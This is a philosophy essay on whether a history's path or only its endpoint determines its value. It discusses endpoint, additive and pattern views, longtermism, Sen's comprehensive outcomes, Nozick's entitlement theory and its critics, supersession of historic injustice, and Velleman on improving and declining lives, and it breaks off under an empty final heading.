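# Does the path of a history matter, or only where it ends?

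## What does it mean to say that the path matters?

In ethics, a history is a stretch of time together with everything that happens in it, such as a person's life or the whole existence of a species. Philosophers disagree about how much of a history to consider when judging whether it is better than another. Some judge a history by where it ends. Some add up the good and bad in every period. Others think the order of the periods matters, or the means by which people got from one period to the next. The disagreement began in work on justice and on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have since extended it to the future of humanity, including futures in which different beings replace humans.

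Whether the path of history matters is easily confused with whether the world is getting better. The philosopher Michal Masny, in *The Shape of History*, separates three questions. The first is what shape history has. Kant thought the human race had always been progressing, while the Greek poet Hesiod put the golden age at the beginning. The second is what explains the shape, with proposed answers ranging from divine providence to technology. The third is whether the shape matters in itself, so that a history that improves is better than one that declines, other things equal. Only the third question is purely about value, and it can be answered without settling the other two. Someone who thinks the world is heading for ruin can still hold that a history that declines is no worse than one that improves, other things equal.

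### Four histories

Suppose a history has three periods of equal length, with the same number of people alive in each. Each period has a single number for how well people fare in it, and higher is better.

| History | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sum | How the last step came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | By changes that people accepted |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 | By changes that people accepted |
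| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | No change |
| D | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | A ruling group imposed it by force |

On the **endpoint view**, only the final, lasting state of a history determines how good it is. A, C and D all finish at 8, so they tie, and B comes last. The tie between A and C is hard to accept, because the people in C's first period fare four times as well as those in A's, and this makes no difference on the endpoint view. Read charitably, the view concerns the condition in which a history settles, rather than its very last moment. If only the last moment counted, a splendid civilisation of a million years with one terrible final afternoon would count as a terrible history, and perhaps all histories would tie, since the stars will burn out some day.

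On the **additive view**, a history's value is the sum of the values of its periods, whatever their order. C ranks first with 24, and the other three tie at 15. B's bad ending makes no difference on this view, since its people enjoy in the first period exactly what A's people enjoy in the third.

Many people are reluctant to accept that A and B are equally good. Masny builds his puzzle on this pair, which he calls Improvement and Decline. Each is a permutation (a reordering) of the other's periods, and he points out that the two could even contain exactly the same people at the same levels of well-being, only at different times. On the **pattern view**, A is still better, because an improving order of periods is better in itself than a declining order of the same periods. Frances Kamm, whom Masny quotes, holds this about single lives. She thinks it is better to start badly and improve than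 to start well and decline, "even when we hold constant all the goods and bads" in the two lives.

The pattern view, as defined, compares only histories that contain the same periods, so it doesn't rank C. To rank C, a defender of the view has to say how much an improving order is worth. It can't plausibly be worth enough to make A better than C. C is at least as good as A in every period and better in two, so if A were better overall, one could improve C by making its early generations worse off.

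Michael Slote's view of lives gives the same verdict on A and B for a different reason. He thinks that what happens late in a life matters more to how good the life is. The 8 therefore counts for more when it comes third, whether or not the values form a rising pattern. If all the weight goes on the last period, Slote's view becomes the endpoint view.

None of these views distinguishes A from D, because the two histories have identical numbers. To distinguish them, we need what Robert Nozick called a historical principle, under which we judge a state of affairs by how it came about. Someone who holds such a principle and thinks force taints what it produces ranks A above D. Strictly, this is a verdict about justice, and it takes a further step to conclude that D is a worse history.

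"The path matters" covers at least two claims. One is that the order of good and bad times matters, which is what differs between A and B. The other is that the manner of getting there matters, which differs between A and D even though the order is the same. A person can consistently care about either and be indifferent to the other. On the narrative view, which David Velleman's work on lives inspired, even the whole table contains too little information, because the value of a history depends on how its events bear on one another. It matters, for example, whether the hardship of A's first period earned the comfort of its third or merely preceded it.

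### Leading somewhere better

Most of the reasons people give for preferring one path to another concern where the paths lead. A country that grows steadily may maintain its institutions better than one that shrinks. People who expect their children to do better may be more generous. A regime that takes power by force may have to keep using force. In these cases the path is instrumentally good or bad, meaning good or bad because of what it brings about. An endpoint theorist can accept all of these reasons, since on any view a path that leads to a better lasting state is worth taking.

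The disputed claim is that a path has final value, meaning value for its own sake and not for its effects. Slote says that the timing of a good matters quite apart from its "producing other good things". Masny likewise asks about improvement and decline with other things held equal.

The numbers in the table help separate a path's effects from its final value, provided that they include all the effects. Suppose that forcing the last step in D leaves people resentful and afraid. Then their welfare is below 8, and the entry should be a 6 or a 7. If hope for the future made life better in A's first period, the 2 already includes that benefit. The question of final value arises only if the entries for A and D are the same once all the effects are included, and someone still thinks D is worse. People often lose track of this stipulation when they judge such cases, because it is hard to imagine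 a violent transition with no aftermath. Some of the dislike people feel for D is probably a reasonable suspicion that the 8 will not last. That suspicion is an excellent reason to avoid force, but it is not evidence that force makes a history worse in itself.

### Why consequentialism is not the endpoint view

Consequentialism is the view that one should judge acts by their outcomes. A consequentialist can still care about the path a history takes, and not only about where it ends. People may think otherwise largely because the word "outcome" suggests only how things end.

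Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, shows why. As Qizilbash (2021) explains in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen broke it into three claims. The first, consequentialism, is that an act is right if and only if the resulting state of affairs is at least as good as those that would have resulted from the alternatives. The second, welfarism, is that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well individuals fare. The third, sum-ranking, is that one collection of individual welfare levels is at least as good as another if and only if its total is at least as large. None of these claims gives special weight to the last moment of a history. If the collection includes everyone who lives during a history, the total counts both the misery of A's first generation and the comfort of its last, and the theory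 gives the additive ranking.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, states the additive view for the whole human future. Let v(t) be the value of humanity at time t, and let τ be the moment at which humanity's future ends. The total value of that future is then

V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = τ,

which is the area under the curve that v traces over time. It equals the average height of the curve multiplied by its length. In the table's terms, A has an average of 5 over three periods, which makes 15, and C an average of 8, which makes 24. Ord also has a symbol for the value of humanity at its final moment, but that quantity does no special work in the total. It is one height among all the others.

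Ord names two assumptions that the formula needs. Value must be at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and separable across time, so that we can date each contribution and then add them up. Many theories meet the second condition, including some that value equality, art or knowledge as well as well-being, but the pattern view does not. If A is better than B because it improves, the extra value belongs to no particular period, since a rise exists only in the relation between periods. Using the area under the curve to argue against the pattern view therefore assumes that the view is false. Ord also says that his framework leaves out any part of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules, and some objections to D may belong to that part.

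### Who comes close to judging by the end

Longtermists, who hold that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions, reach the conclusions that most resemble the endpoint view. Nicholas Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general trajectory along which "our descendants" develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. These descendants include any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the thesis that in the most important decisions of today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. By the far future they mean everything after, say, the next hundred years.

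Their reason is the number of people still to come. The smallest of the scenarios they borrow has ten billion lives in each century for ten thousand centuries, or 10^14 lives. The largest, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10^45. Even in the smallest, the coming century holds about one ten-thousandth of all future lives. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they stated the practical conclusion more strongly, saying that one can often start by ignoring the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, which "act as little more than tie-breakers".

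This mimics the endpoint view. If each of the four histories continues for ten thousand more periods at the level it reached in its third, A and D total 80,015, C totals 80,024, and B totals 20,015. C's lead over A is then only about one part in nine thousand, so anyone who rounds the totals will rank A, C and D as equally good and B as much worse, which is the endpoint ranking.

An additive longtermist resembles an endpoint theorist only in practice. Greaves and MacAskill assume in their main argument that overall value is the sum of near-future and far-future value, and they deny that near-future benefits are small in absolute terms. C is still ahead of A by 9 units, and those units stand for how people's lives went. The rounding also fails when two options lead to the same long future. The 80,000 then appears on both sides and cancels, so the comparison depends entirely on what happened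 along the way. In that case the endpoint theorist has nothing left to compare, but the longtermist can still use the tie-breakers to choose.

### Sen's two kinds of outcome

Adding up the periods still leaves A and D level, but on Sen's view a consequentialist can prefer A. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that a person who maximises may have preferences that depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. In *The idea of justice*, he sets out the distinction he drew in that paper between a culmination outcome, which is the final result alone, and a comprehensive outcome, which is the result together with the process that led to it.

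Sen's plainest example is a presidential candidate who might want "to win the election fairly" and not just to win it. Rigging the vote would deliver the culmination outcome, in which the candidate holds office. But it would not give the candidate what they wanted, which was a comprehensive outcome. Sen also compares people who starve through circumstances beyond anyone's control with people whom others deliberately starve. The victims are equally dead, and both events are tragedies, but he thinks that they cannot have the same connection with justice.

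He finds the same thought in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*, where the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle. Readers often think Arjuna looks only at consequences, while his adviser Krishna tells him to do his duty regardless. Sen notices that Arjuna is troubled by more than the number of deaths. Arjuna is also troubled that he would do much of the killing himself and that some of the dead would be people he loves.

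Sen also rejects judging by process alone. He discusses the motto of the emperor Ferdinand I, "let justice be done, though the world perish", and remarks that if the world did perish there would be little to celebrate. A comprehensive outcome includes both the ending and the route to it. In the table, A and D have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, so a consequentialist who judges by comprehensive outcomes can rank A higher and still hold that outcomes are what count.

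Qizilbash calls this position broad consequentialism and contrasts it with a narrow kind that admits only culmination outcomes. He uses the contrast to clear up confusion about whether Sen's capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, is consequentialist. The economist Kotaro Suzumura classified the approach as consequentialist in one paper and as non-consequentialist in a later one, and Qizilbash attributes the second classification to the narrow reading of "outcome".

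The choice between the readings can change which of two worlds ranks higher. Qizilbash adapts a case from Sen in which a woman and a man differ only in life expectancy. Without discrimination, she can expect to live 77 years and he 71, because women have a biological advantage. With discrimination against her, both can expect 74. The total is 148 years either way, so a judge who looks only at the lifespans and gives some weight to equality must prefer the world with discrimination. A judge who also counts the discrimination can prefer the other world, and as Qizilbash interprets Sen, he would think that reasonable.

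If a consequentialist may count anything at all as part of the outcome, the label no longer rules much out, and Sen himself shows little attachment to it. But Qizilbash notes that consequentialism as a moral theory also has a maximising structure. It tells people to choose an outcome that no available alternative improves on. A broad consequentialist who thinks forced transitions bad in themselves will therefore weigh them against other bad things and, if nothing else is at stake, will force one transition to prevent two. Someone who thinks people have a right not to have such a change forced on them will refuse, though both of them rank A above D.

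## Does the way a situation came about decide whether it is just?

Someone who refuses to force a change on people, even to prevent two other forced changes, thinks about rights much as the American philosopher Robert Nozick did. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever good might result. He also argued that a distribution of property is just if people came by what they own in the right way, no matter how equal the shares are, how large the total is or whether the rich deserve their wealth.

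He aimed much of the argument at his Harvard colleague John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had defended the difference principle. Under this principle, roughly, inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off as well off as possible.

### What a table of incomes leaves out

Nozick sorts principles of distributive justice by the information needed to apply them. Applying a current time-slice principle requires knowing only the shares at a single moment, not who holds which share. An egalitarian of this kind would find the same fault whether Ada had ten and Ben five or Ben had ten and Ada five. End-result principles, which Nozick also calls end-state principles, are a broader class. They don't depend on where the shares came from either, but they can cover shares over a longer period, such as a whole working life.

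To apply a historical principle, you have to know what happened in the past. Nozick gives the example of a convicted murderer in prison. To decide whether his low standard of living is just, people don't only compare it with everyone else's, but also ask what he did.

Nozick calls a principle patterned if it says that people's shares should vary with some feature such as merit, effort or need. (This is unrelated to the pattern view, which concerns the order of good and bad periods.) A patterned principle can also be historical, since distributing by merit requires knowing what people have done. Distribution by IQ would be patterned but not historical, because a test today would show what each person should get. Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned. One person may be rich from wages, another from a bet and a third from an admirer's gift, and no single feature of these people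 explains their shares. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* notes that he thought a transfer's legitimacy did not depend on whether the recipient deserved it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates his complaint about end-result principles with three possible distributions of income among three people.

| Distribution | Ada | Ben | Cora | Total |
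|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total income picks distribution 2. An egalitarian picks distribution 1, and so does a follower of the difference principle, because the lowest income is 9 in distribution 1 and 4 or 8 in the others. Suppose, however, that in distribution 2 Ada is Ben's slave and Cora is the overseer. In distribution 1, Ada is partly free, but Ben and Cora can still exploit her like a slave for one week in every month. In distribution 3, she is entirely free. Most people who learn this history will want distribution 3, which none of the three principles selected.

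The example is good evidence that a table of incomes is not enough, but much weaker evidence that only the origin of the incomes matters. Rawls, for instance, gives equal basic liberties priority over the difference principle, so he would reject slavery before looking at anyone's income. Part of the example's force also comes from using income as the measure, since a table of how well people fare would record some of the misery of slavery.

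### Acquisition, transfer and rectification

Nozick's entitlement theory has three parts. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone can come to own something that nobody owned before. The principle of justice in transfer covers how ownership can pass from one person to another, such as by sale or gift. The principle of rectification covers what should happen when someone violates either of the first two. A person is entitled to a holding only if it came to them through just acquisition, through just transfer from someone entitled to it, or through the correction of an earlier wrong. A whole distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have.

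Nozick reaches this theory from a premise he shares with Rawls, that persons are separate. A person may reasonably accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. When one person loses so that another can benefit, nothing makes up the first person's loss. Nozick infers that "no moral balancing act can take place among us", and that imposing losses on some people for an overall social good fails to respect them. He counts a fair-looking distribution as one more overall social good. Whether someone's holding is just therefore can't depend on what it contributes to the distribution, which leaves how the person got it.

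Rawls would reject Nozick's inference from social goods in general to fair distributions. He agrees with Nozick that no one may sacrifice some people to raise a total, but this shared premise doesn't settle which of them is right. Rawls thinks that respect for separate persons means living under principles that each of them would agree to in fair conditions, and he argues that they would agree to the difference principle.

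Nozick also says little about what his principles contain, calling each a "complicated truth" that he doesn't try to state. The philosopher G. A. Cohen took him to mean that any process free of injustice passes on ownership, and offered a counterexample. Someone's rolling pin rolls down a hill into a neighbour's kitchen, and the neighbour mistakes it for one they had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the neighbour doesn't own the pin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Cohen misread Nozick, who required more of a just transfer than the absence of injustice. Readers have to supply the missing condition, presumably that the owner knew about the transfer and agreed to it.

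Nozick's theory does include one check on results. Following John Locke, he says people have a complaint if others' acquisitions leave them worse off than they would have been had natural resources stayed in common use. The owners can then keep what they have if they compensate those people. Nozick sets the baseline low and thinks free markets easily meet it. He denies that the condition is an end-state principle, because it concerns how certain acts affect others rather than the overall distribution.

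### The Wilt Chamberlain example

Nozick's best-known argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. Suppose, for example, that it is an equal one, in which a million basketball fans and the star player Wilt Chamberlain have $10,000 each. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. Over the season, the million fans each attend one game and happily drop a quarter into a separate box with his name on it. Each fan now has $9,999.75, and Chamberlain has $260,000, which is 26 times as much.

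If only equality is just, the new distribution is unjust. But it is hard to explain how the injustice arose. Everyone was entitled to the $10,000, everyone who paid did so freely, and people who didn't go to the games still have the shares they had before. Pointing out that the new distribution is unequal doesn't explain the injustice, because whether justice requires equality is what is in dispute. Nozick's general principle is that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

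Nozick's other objection is that the fans' ownership of their $10,000 surely included the right to give a quarter of a dollar to Chamberlain. If the state restores equality by returning the quarters, the fans have seen the games for free and Chamberlain has played a season unpaid. Nozick complains that patterned principles give people shares without the right to choose what to do with them. The philosopher Hillel Steiner joked that such theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

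Nozick argues that patterned principles undermine themselves when applied repeatedly, because each round takes back what the previous round gave. He isn't accusing egalitarians of wanting to ban the ticket sales, and he doesn't need to assume that liberty outranks every other value. In a separate argument, which starts from premises outside patterned theories, he says that taxing earnings to maintain a pattern amounts to taking hours of people's labour and makes those who run the system part-owners of everyone else. That argument depends on the earnings belonging wholly to the worker before tax, which Rawls disputes.

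### What the spectators agreed to

Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), denied that the steps in the story were as innocent as they look. The fans were willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain, but they didn't necessarily want him to have the money, and might have been just as content to pay it into a public fund. Nor did any of them agree to live in a society in which one person has 26 times as much as anyone else, with the power over others that such wealth can bring.

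Nozick can answer that an exchange binds people even when they dislike the combined effect of everyone's exchanges. Someone who buys from an online shop can't ask for a refund on the grounds that high-street shops have closed. This seems right about the fans, who got what they paid for. It is a weaker answer to Cohen's objection on behalf of people who bought no tickets.

Nozick said that these third parties still have their legitimate shares. Cohen replied that what a share is worth to its owner depends on what other people have. Suppose ten families with $10,000 each want to rent the same house by the sea, and each has a fair chance of getting it. If Chamberlain wants it too, none of them has much chance, although each still has its $10,000. The same goes for political influence. People not yet born may have the most reason to complain, since they will grow up under whatever distribution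 the ticket sales produce, without ever having had a share in the equal one.

A Nozickian can say that nobody has a right to be free of richer rivals, just as no shopkeeper has a right to be free of competitors. The disagreement is then about whether a just starting share was a sum of money or a standing relative to others. An egalitarian who chose the starting distribution to give people equal standing never gave anyone the right to upset it. Nozick lets the reader choose any starting distribution, but his argument works only if people have full rights to transfer their shares.

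### Fair steps and a fair background

Rawls argued that an agreement is fair only if people make it in fair conditions, and that a series of separate agreements can gradually destroy those conditions even if nobody acts unfairly in any of them. Over generations, fortunes build up, some families come to own most of the land, and employers face workers who can't afford to refuse their terms. If he is right, we can't tell whether a history is just by inspecting each step separately, and society needs institutions, such as inheritance taxes and public education, that keep restoring fair conditions.

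This also changes what Chamberlain can claim. On Rawls's account, nobody has an unconditional right to a sum of money on a given day. People have a just claim to the income they earn over a lifetime under rules designed to make the worst off as well off as possible. If the rules include a 70% tax on large windfalls, Chamberlain keeps $75,000 of his $250,000 and has no grounds for complaint, because he knew the rules when he signed the contract. Rawls says that under such a system there are "no unannounced and unpredictable interferences" with what citizens expect and acquire.

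The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that Rawls can keep this promise. People's preferences, skills and opportunities change in ways nobody foresees, so a government that keeps aiming at the highest possible income for the worst off will have to keep changing the rules. Rawls himself wrote that "adjustments in the basic structure are always necessary". Some of these changes will take from people what they had earned under the earlier rules. How serious this is depends on what the earlier rules entitled people to. Someone who knows that the legislature can change the tax rate next year hasn't lost an entitlement when it does.

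History matters in Rawls's account too. Once the institutions are fair, what each person is entitled to depends on what they did under the rules, so nobody can work it out just from a table of who has what. He and Nozick disagree mainly about which rules make a history just.

### Patterns that are not time slices

Nozick concluded that no one can maintain an end-state or patterned principle without continuous interference in people's lives. Schmidtz (2006), in *Nozick*, agrees that time-slice principles have a major problem, but points out that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles. His example is two families, the Smiths and the Joneses, who do the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses are three years older, started three years earlier and get seniority raises that the Smiths will not get for another three years.

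Suppose pay starts at 30 and rises by 1 each year over a forty-year career. In every year when both families are at work, the Joneses earn 3 more, so a time-slice egalitarian sees an injustice in each of those years. Over a career each family earns 1,980, so an egalitarian about lifetime income sees none. Neither egalitarian considers how the incomes came about, and they differ much as the endpoint view differs from the additive view, since one looks at income at a moment and the other at its sum over time.

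An egalitarian about lifetime income has no reason to correct people's shares every week and could use a predictable tax instead. This answers much of Nozick's objection that maintaining equality requires continuous interference, but Chamberlain's $250,000 still upsets equality of lifetime incomes unless something offsets it. Less demanding principles are less vulnerable to the objection. If justice required only that nobody's lifetime income fall below some minimum, a million people could each spend a quarter on basketball without coming close to violating it.

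### Nozick on past wrongs

On Nozick's entitlement theory, a person justly owns something only if every earlier transfer of it was just. Someone who buys a stolen goat from the thief, or from the thief's customer, does not own it. One theft therefore leaves every later holder without a title until someone rectifies the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the history of almost all existing holdings includes murder, plunder, enslavement or fraud. So whether those holdings are just depends on the principle of rectification, the part of the theory Nozick says least about.

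Nozick suggests estimating what would have happened without the injustice. That is easy if someone took a neighbour's goat yesterday, but if a field was seized 200 years ago, nobody knows whether the rightful owner would have sold it or left it to a different child. At the end of his chapter on distributive justice, he suggests rough payments to classes of people who are probably worse off because of past injustices, funded by taxes on classes who are probably better off. He also suggests that an end-state principle might guide the payments, so he may need the kind of principle the chapter argues against. He mentions the difference principle as a candidate but immediately doubts it. He allows that past injustices might be great enough to justify, in the short run, a more extensive state than the minimal one he defends.

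States raise the same problem as property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing E. F. Paul, describes a hypothetical gang that seizes an apparatus of power built up through years of murder and plunder, then has a change of heart and uses it only to protect people's rights. It seems the legitimacy of their state should depend mostly on how they behave now. Ralf Bader instead uses Nozick's argument to claim that, just as economic rectification moves people towards the holdings they would have had without injustice, political rectification should move them towards the institutions that would have arisen without it, which for Nozick means a minimal state. On this reading, the reformed gang has arrived at the right institution despite its past.

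### Can changed circumstances cancel an old claim?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that an old wrong need not keep its force forever. He was especially concerned with the land that white settlers had taken from the Maori of New Zealand, his home country. He accepted that the taking was unjust and asked what follows from it now.

*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) adapts Waldron's argument about watering holes to explorers who crash-land on a small planet. The explorers form three groups, each with a bundle of resources that is enough for one group to flourish. While every group has its own bundle, it is just for each to keep the others out. Several generations later, a natural disaster destroys the second group's bundle, and that group can reach only the first group's. If the two groups share it, both will survive,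 though neither will flourish. Because circumstances have changed, it would now be unjust for the first group to keep the second out.

Suppose that the second group had seized part of the first group's bundle at the start, when the second group still had plenty of its own. That injustice went on for generations, and then the same disaster struck. The people now living in the second group did nothing wrong, and they will die if they have to give the resources back. In these circumstances justice permits them to use what their ancestors took. Waldron would say that their present claim has superseded the historic one.

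He thinks that something similar may have happened with Indigenous land in New Zealand, Australia and North America. As Lambrecht (2025) sets out the argument in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, the newcomers' descendants have lived on the land for generations, they depend on it for survival, and it has become central to their families' identity. The argument is that this gives them a right to the land, and that taking it away would be a serious new wrong.

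On the planet, a disaster unconnected with the theft created the need, whereas the newcomers' dependence on the land grew out of the taking itself. If dependence of that kind can cancel a claim, people who seize land do best to hold on to it and raise children there. This suggests that attachment to stolen land should count for less than the need to survive, though it doesn't refute Waldron, since the children are innocent and have lives to protect.

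Whether a claim has lapsed also depends on the facts of each case. Lambrecht lists several philosophers who accept or partly accept the idea that claims can lapse but limit its reach. Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore distinguish full from partial supersession, and think that in many cases circumstances haven't changed enough. Julio Montero would apply the idea only where people lack the minimum that justice requires. Others argue that the injustice is structural and still going on. By contrast, according to Truccone in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, Daniel Loewe holds that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should take precedence over historical claims to territory.

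### What the wrongdoer still owes

Harrison accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution, meaning the return of the very thing someone took, but denies that they defeat a claim to reparation, which is whatever the wrongdoer must do to make up for the victim's injury. Lambrecht explains the difference with a bicycle. If I steal your bicycle and keep it for a month, I owe you the bicycle and the bus fares you paid in the meantime. If I destroy it, I can't return it, but I still owe you money and an apology. Likewise, the descendants of those who seized the land may be entitled to stay on it, but may still have to pay for its use, apologise and restore institutions of self-government.

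Harrison adds a case in which what people owe depends on how their situation came about. Suppose the third group of explorers helps the first group drive out the second, and gives the first group enough resources to bring it near the level it would have reached without the theft. The second group still owes the first something, and no amount of help from innocent outsiders changes that. If Harrison is right, we cannot tell whether one group owes another just by looking at what each has now.

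On Harrison's account, a claim to reparation requires an injury. Lambrecht thinks this requirement is mistaken. The usual test of injury is whether people are worse off than they would have been without the wrong. But an event as large as colonisation changes who meets whom and when they have children, so many people alive today would never have existed without it, and by this test it did not injure them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Another difficulty is Motchoulski's objection, the subject of *Reparations, Relational Equality, and Causation*, that too much has happened since the injustice for anyone to know which present harms it caused.

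Lambrecht solves this by basing the claim on the wrong itself, so that people have a claim to redress if and only if someone wronged them, whether or not it left them worse off. In an example from Arthur Ripstein, a man breaks into a house, sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away and leaves no trace. The owner has lost nothing, but the man has wronged him. Lambrecht keeps Harrison's distinction between restitution and reparation, and so can agree with Waldron that the land stays with its present holders while holding that the debt remains.

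This avoids having to compare the living with people who might have existed instead. But it requires that someone has wronged the living claimants, and the people who first lost the land are dead. One possibility is that each generation is wronged again when it doesn't receive what it is owed, and Lambrecht allows that historical wrongs can be ongoing. Another is that descendants inherit the claim, as they might inherit the right to be repaid a loan. A third is to assign the claim to a people or tribe that existed before the wrong and still exists, though David Heyd, in the collection that Truccone introduces, argues that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the non-identity problem. The prospects for very old claims depend more on which of these works than on the supersession thesis.

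### Justice, goodness and slope

These claims about justice don't settle how good a history is. Suppose the members of a free society gamble, drink and give away what they have until they are all poor. Nobody steals, and nobody's acquisitions leave others worse off, so on Nozick's theory every distribution along the way is just. One can still consistently say that the history is sad and that a thriftier one would have been better. The theory also doesn't measure how unjust a history is. A holding either has the right history or lacks it, and the three principles don't determine how much extra happiness, if any, would make up for one theft. Anyone who thinks that force makes one of the four histories worse than its peaceful counterpart therefore needs another basis for that ranking.

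In Nozick's theory, it also doesn't matter whether people become better or worse off over time. He judges each step only by whether the people who took it had the right to. The society of gamblers is therefore wholly just, even though it declines throughout. If a conqueror seizes a poor country, builds roads and hospitals and doubles everyone's income, the resulting history improves but is unjust from the first day.

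Reversing the order of events can change Nozick's verdict because it can turn one kind of transfer into another, not because it turns a rise into a fall. If Ben steals Ada's goat, the same events in reverse show Ben giving Ada a goat, so the theft becomes a gift. The entitlement theory therefore gives no reason to prefer improvement to decline for its own sake. Nozick later discussed whether a life should get better over time, but in a different book and on different grounds.

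## Is a life that improves better than one that declines by the same amounts?

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick argues that even if we cared only about happiness, we would care about more than the total amount in a life. He imagines a graph of one person's happiness over time. If only the total mattered, we would be indifferent between a line that climbs throughout life and one that falls, as long as the area under each was the same. Nozick thinks most of us would prefer the climbing line, and he asks which we would choose for our children.

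The two lives below have equal totals and opposite slopes. Each number is how well the person fares during a stage of twenty years.

| Life | Childhood and youth | Early adulthood | Middle age | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Downhill | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Nozick thinks we would give up some happiness for an upward slope, so he treats the slope as more than a tie-breaker. If the downhill life scored 3 in old age, its total would be 21, and on his account most of us would still choose the uphill life with 20. He allows that a vastly larger total might change the choice. He says we want a better "narrative direction", but the graph contains no narrative. The line would look the same whether someone's happiness climbed for forty years because of hard work or because of a series of better antidepressants, so Nozick is defending the pattern view,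 applied to a life.

Some philosophers reject the preference for lives that improve. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Steven Cahn and Christine Vitrano (2025) argue that it comes from playing down the advantages of early success and playing up those of late success. They compare two philosophers who receive their doctorates in the same year, one of whom publishes a key work in epistemology within a decade and receives an appointment because of it. Early success has more time to lead to further benefits. But if it does, the two careers no longer have equal totals, so the example gives people a good reason to want success early but is not evidence about lives whose totals are equal.

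### Velleman's two lives

Philosophers now usually discuss this problem in the form David Velleman gave it in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). One life begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and moves through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and a miserable old age. We can suppose that each moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other. Velleman thinks the improving life will still seem better to most people. He means better for the person who lives it, whether or not it would make a better story.

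Velleman distinguishes momentary well-being, which is how well someone is faring at a given time, from how good the whole life is for that person. On the additive view, a life's value is just the sum of its momentary well-being. Velleman suspects that a defender of this view will accuse people who prefer the uphill life of ignoring the stipulation that both lives contain the same total good. Perhaps they assume that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity, which would give the uphill life a higher total. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks people asked for a reason would say that they prefer improvement to deterioration, other things being equal, and not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. But this is a guess about what people would say, and people are often wrong about why they prefer something, so the accusation could still be right.

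He doesn't claim that the uphill life is better, only that a reasonable person could judge it so. He also mentions people who would prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment, and Sen's preference for well-being spread evenly over a life. If the additive view were true, no one could have a good reason for any of these preferences between lives with equal totals.

The modest premise that it is reasonable to think the uphill life better does not show that it is better. A mathematician can reasonably believe a conjecture that is necessarily false, and an additive theorist can likewise accept that the belief about the uphill life is reasonable but hold that it is mistaken. To refute the additive view, Velleman needs at least one of his judgements about lives to be true, though not necessarily this one.

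### Does a bad childhood set a limit?

Velleman's next argument, which he borrows from the philosopher Connie Rosati, is that the additive view lets the early years of a life limit how good or bad the whole can be. Suppose someone lives for eighty years and each year scores from 0 to 10. If the first fifteen years score 2 each, the life's total can't exceed 680. If they score 9 each, the total can't fall below 135. Velleman finds this absurd. When we read the opening chapters of a biography, we don't think an unhappy childhood has already limited how well the life can turn out.

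The limits are looser than he suggests. The unhappy child who then has sixty-five years at 9 ends with 615, and the happy child who then has sixty-five years at 7 ends with 590. An additive theorist can therefore agree with the reader of the biography that nearly everything is still undecided. It also seems natural to say that a person with a wretched childhood has lost something no later success can restore.

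Rosati pointed out to Velleman that people sometimes regret having started too late on a career or a relationship, as if the delay had permanently lowered the value of their lives. He replies that he denies only that early misfortune must lower a life's value, and that such people usually regret starting late on a project that matters to them, not how they felt at the time. His explanation is plausible for careers but less so for childhood misery. Velleman thinks later events can change how much a childhood contributes to a life's value, whereas on the additive view its contribution stays fixed at 30 points.

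### Ten good years, early or late

Michael Slote had already compared two politicians to argue that timing matters. One has no power early in his career, then gains it, achieves much and dies in office at a decent old age. The other gains the same office young, achieves just as much, then loses power for good. Slote thinks our immediate reaction is that the first man was more fortunate, and he infers that goods count for more when they come late.

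Velleman shares the reaction but rejects the inference. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his own life, not even his present age, and who can choose ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't much care which, and might even prefer to enjoy success while young. But the politician would care a great deal if he learned that the later decade would complete a slow ascent and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall. Slote's example is therefore persuasive because of what comes before and after the good years.

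If the politician is indifferent, Velleman has shown that people don't want success simply to come late. But a defender of the pattern view can accept this, because a success at the top of a long climb is part of a rising curve, while a success before a fall is part of a descending one. To separate the story of a life from its curve, Velleman needs to compare lives that have the same curve but different stories.

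### Different stories with the same curve

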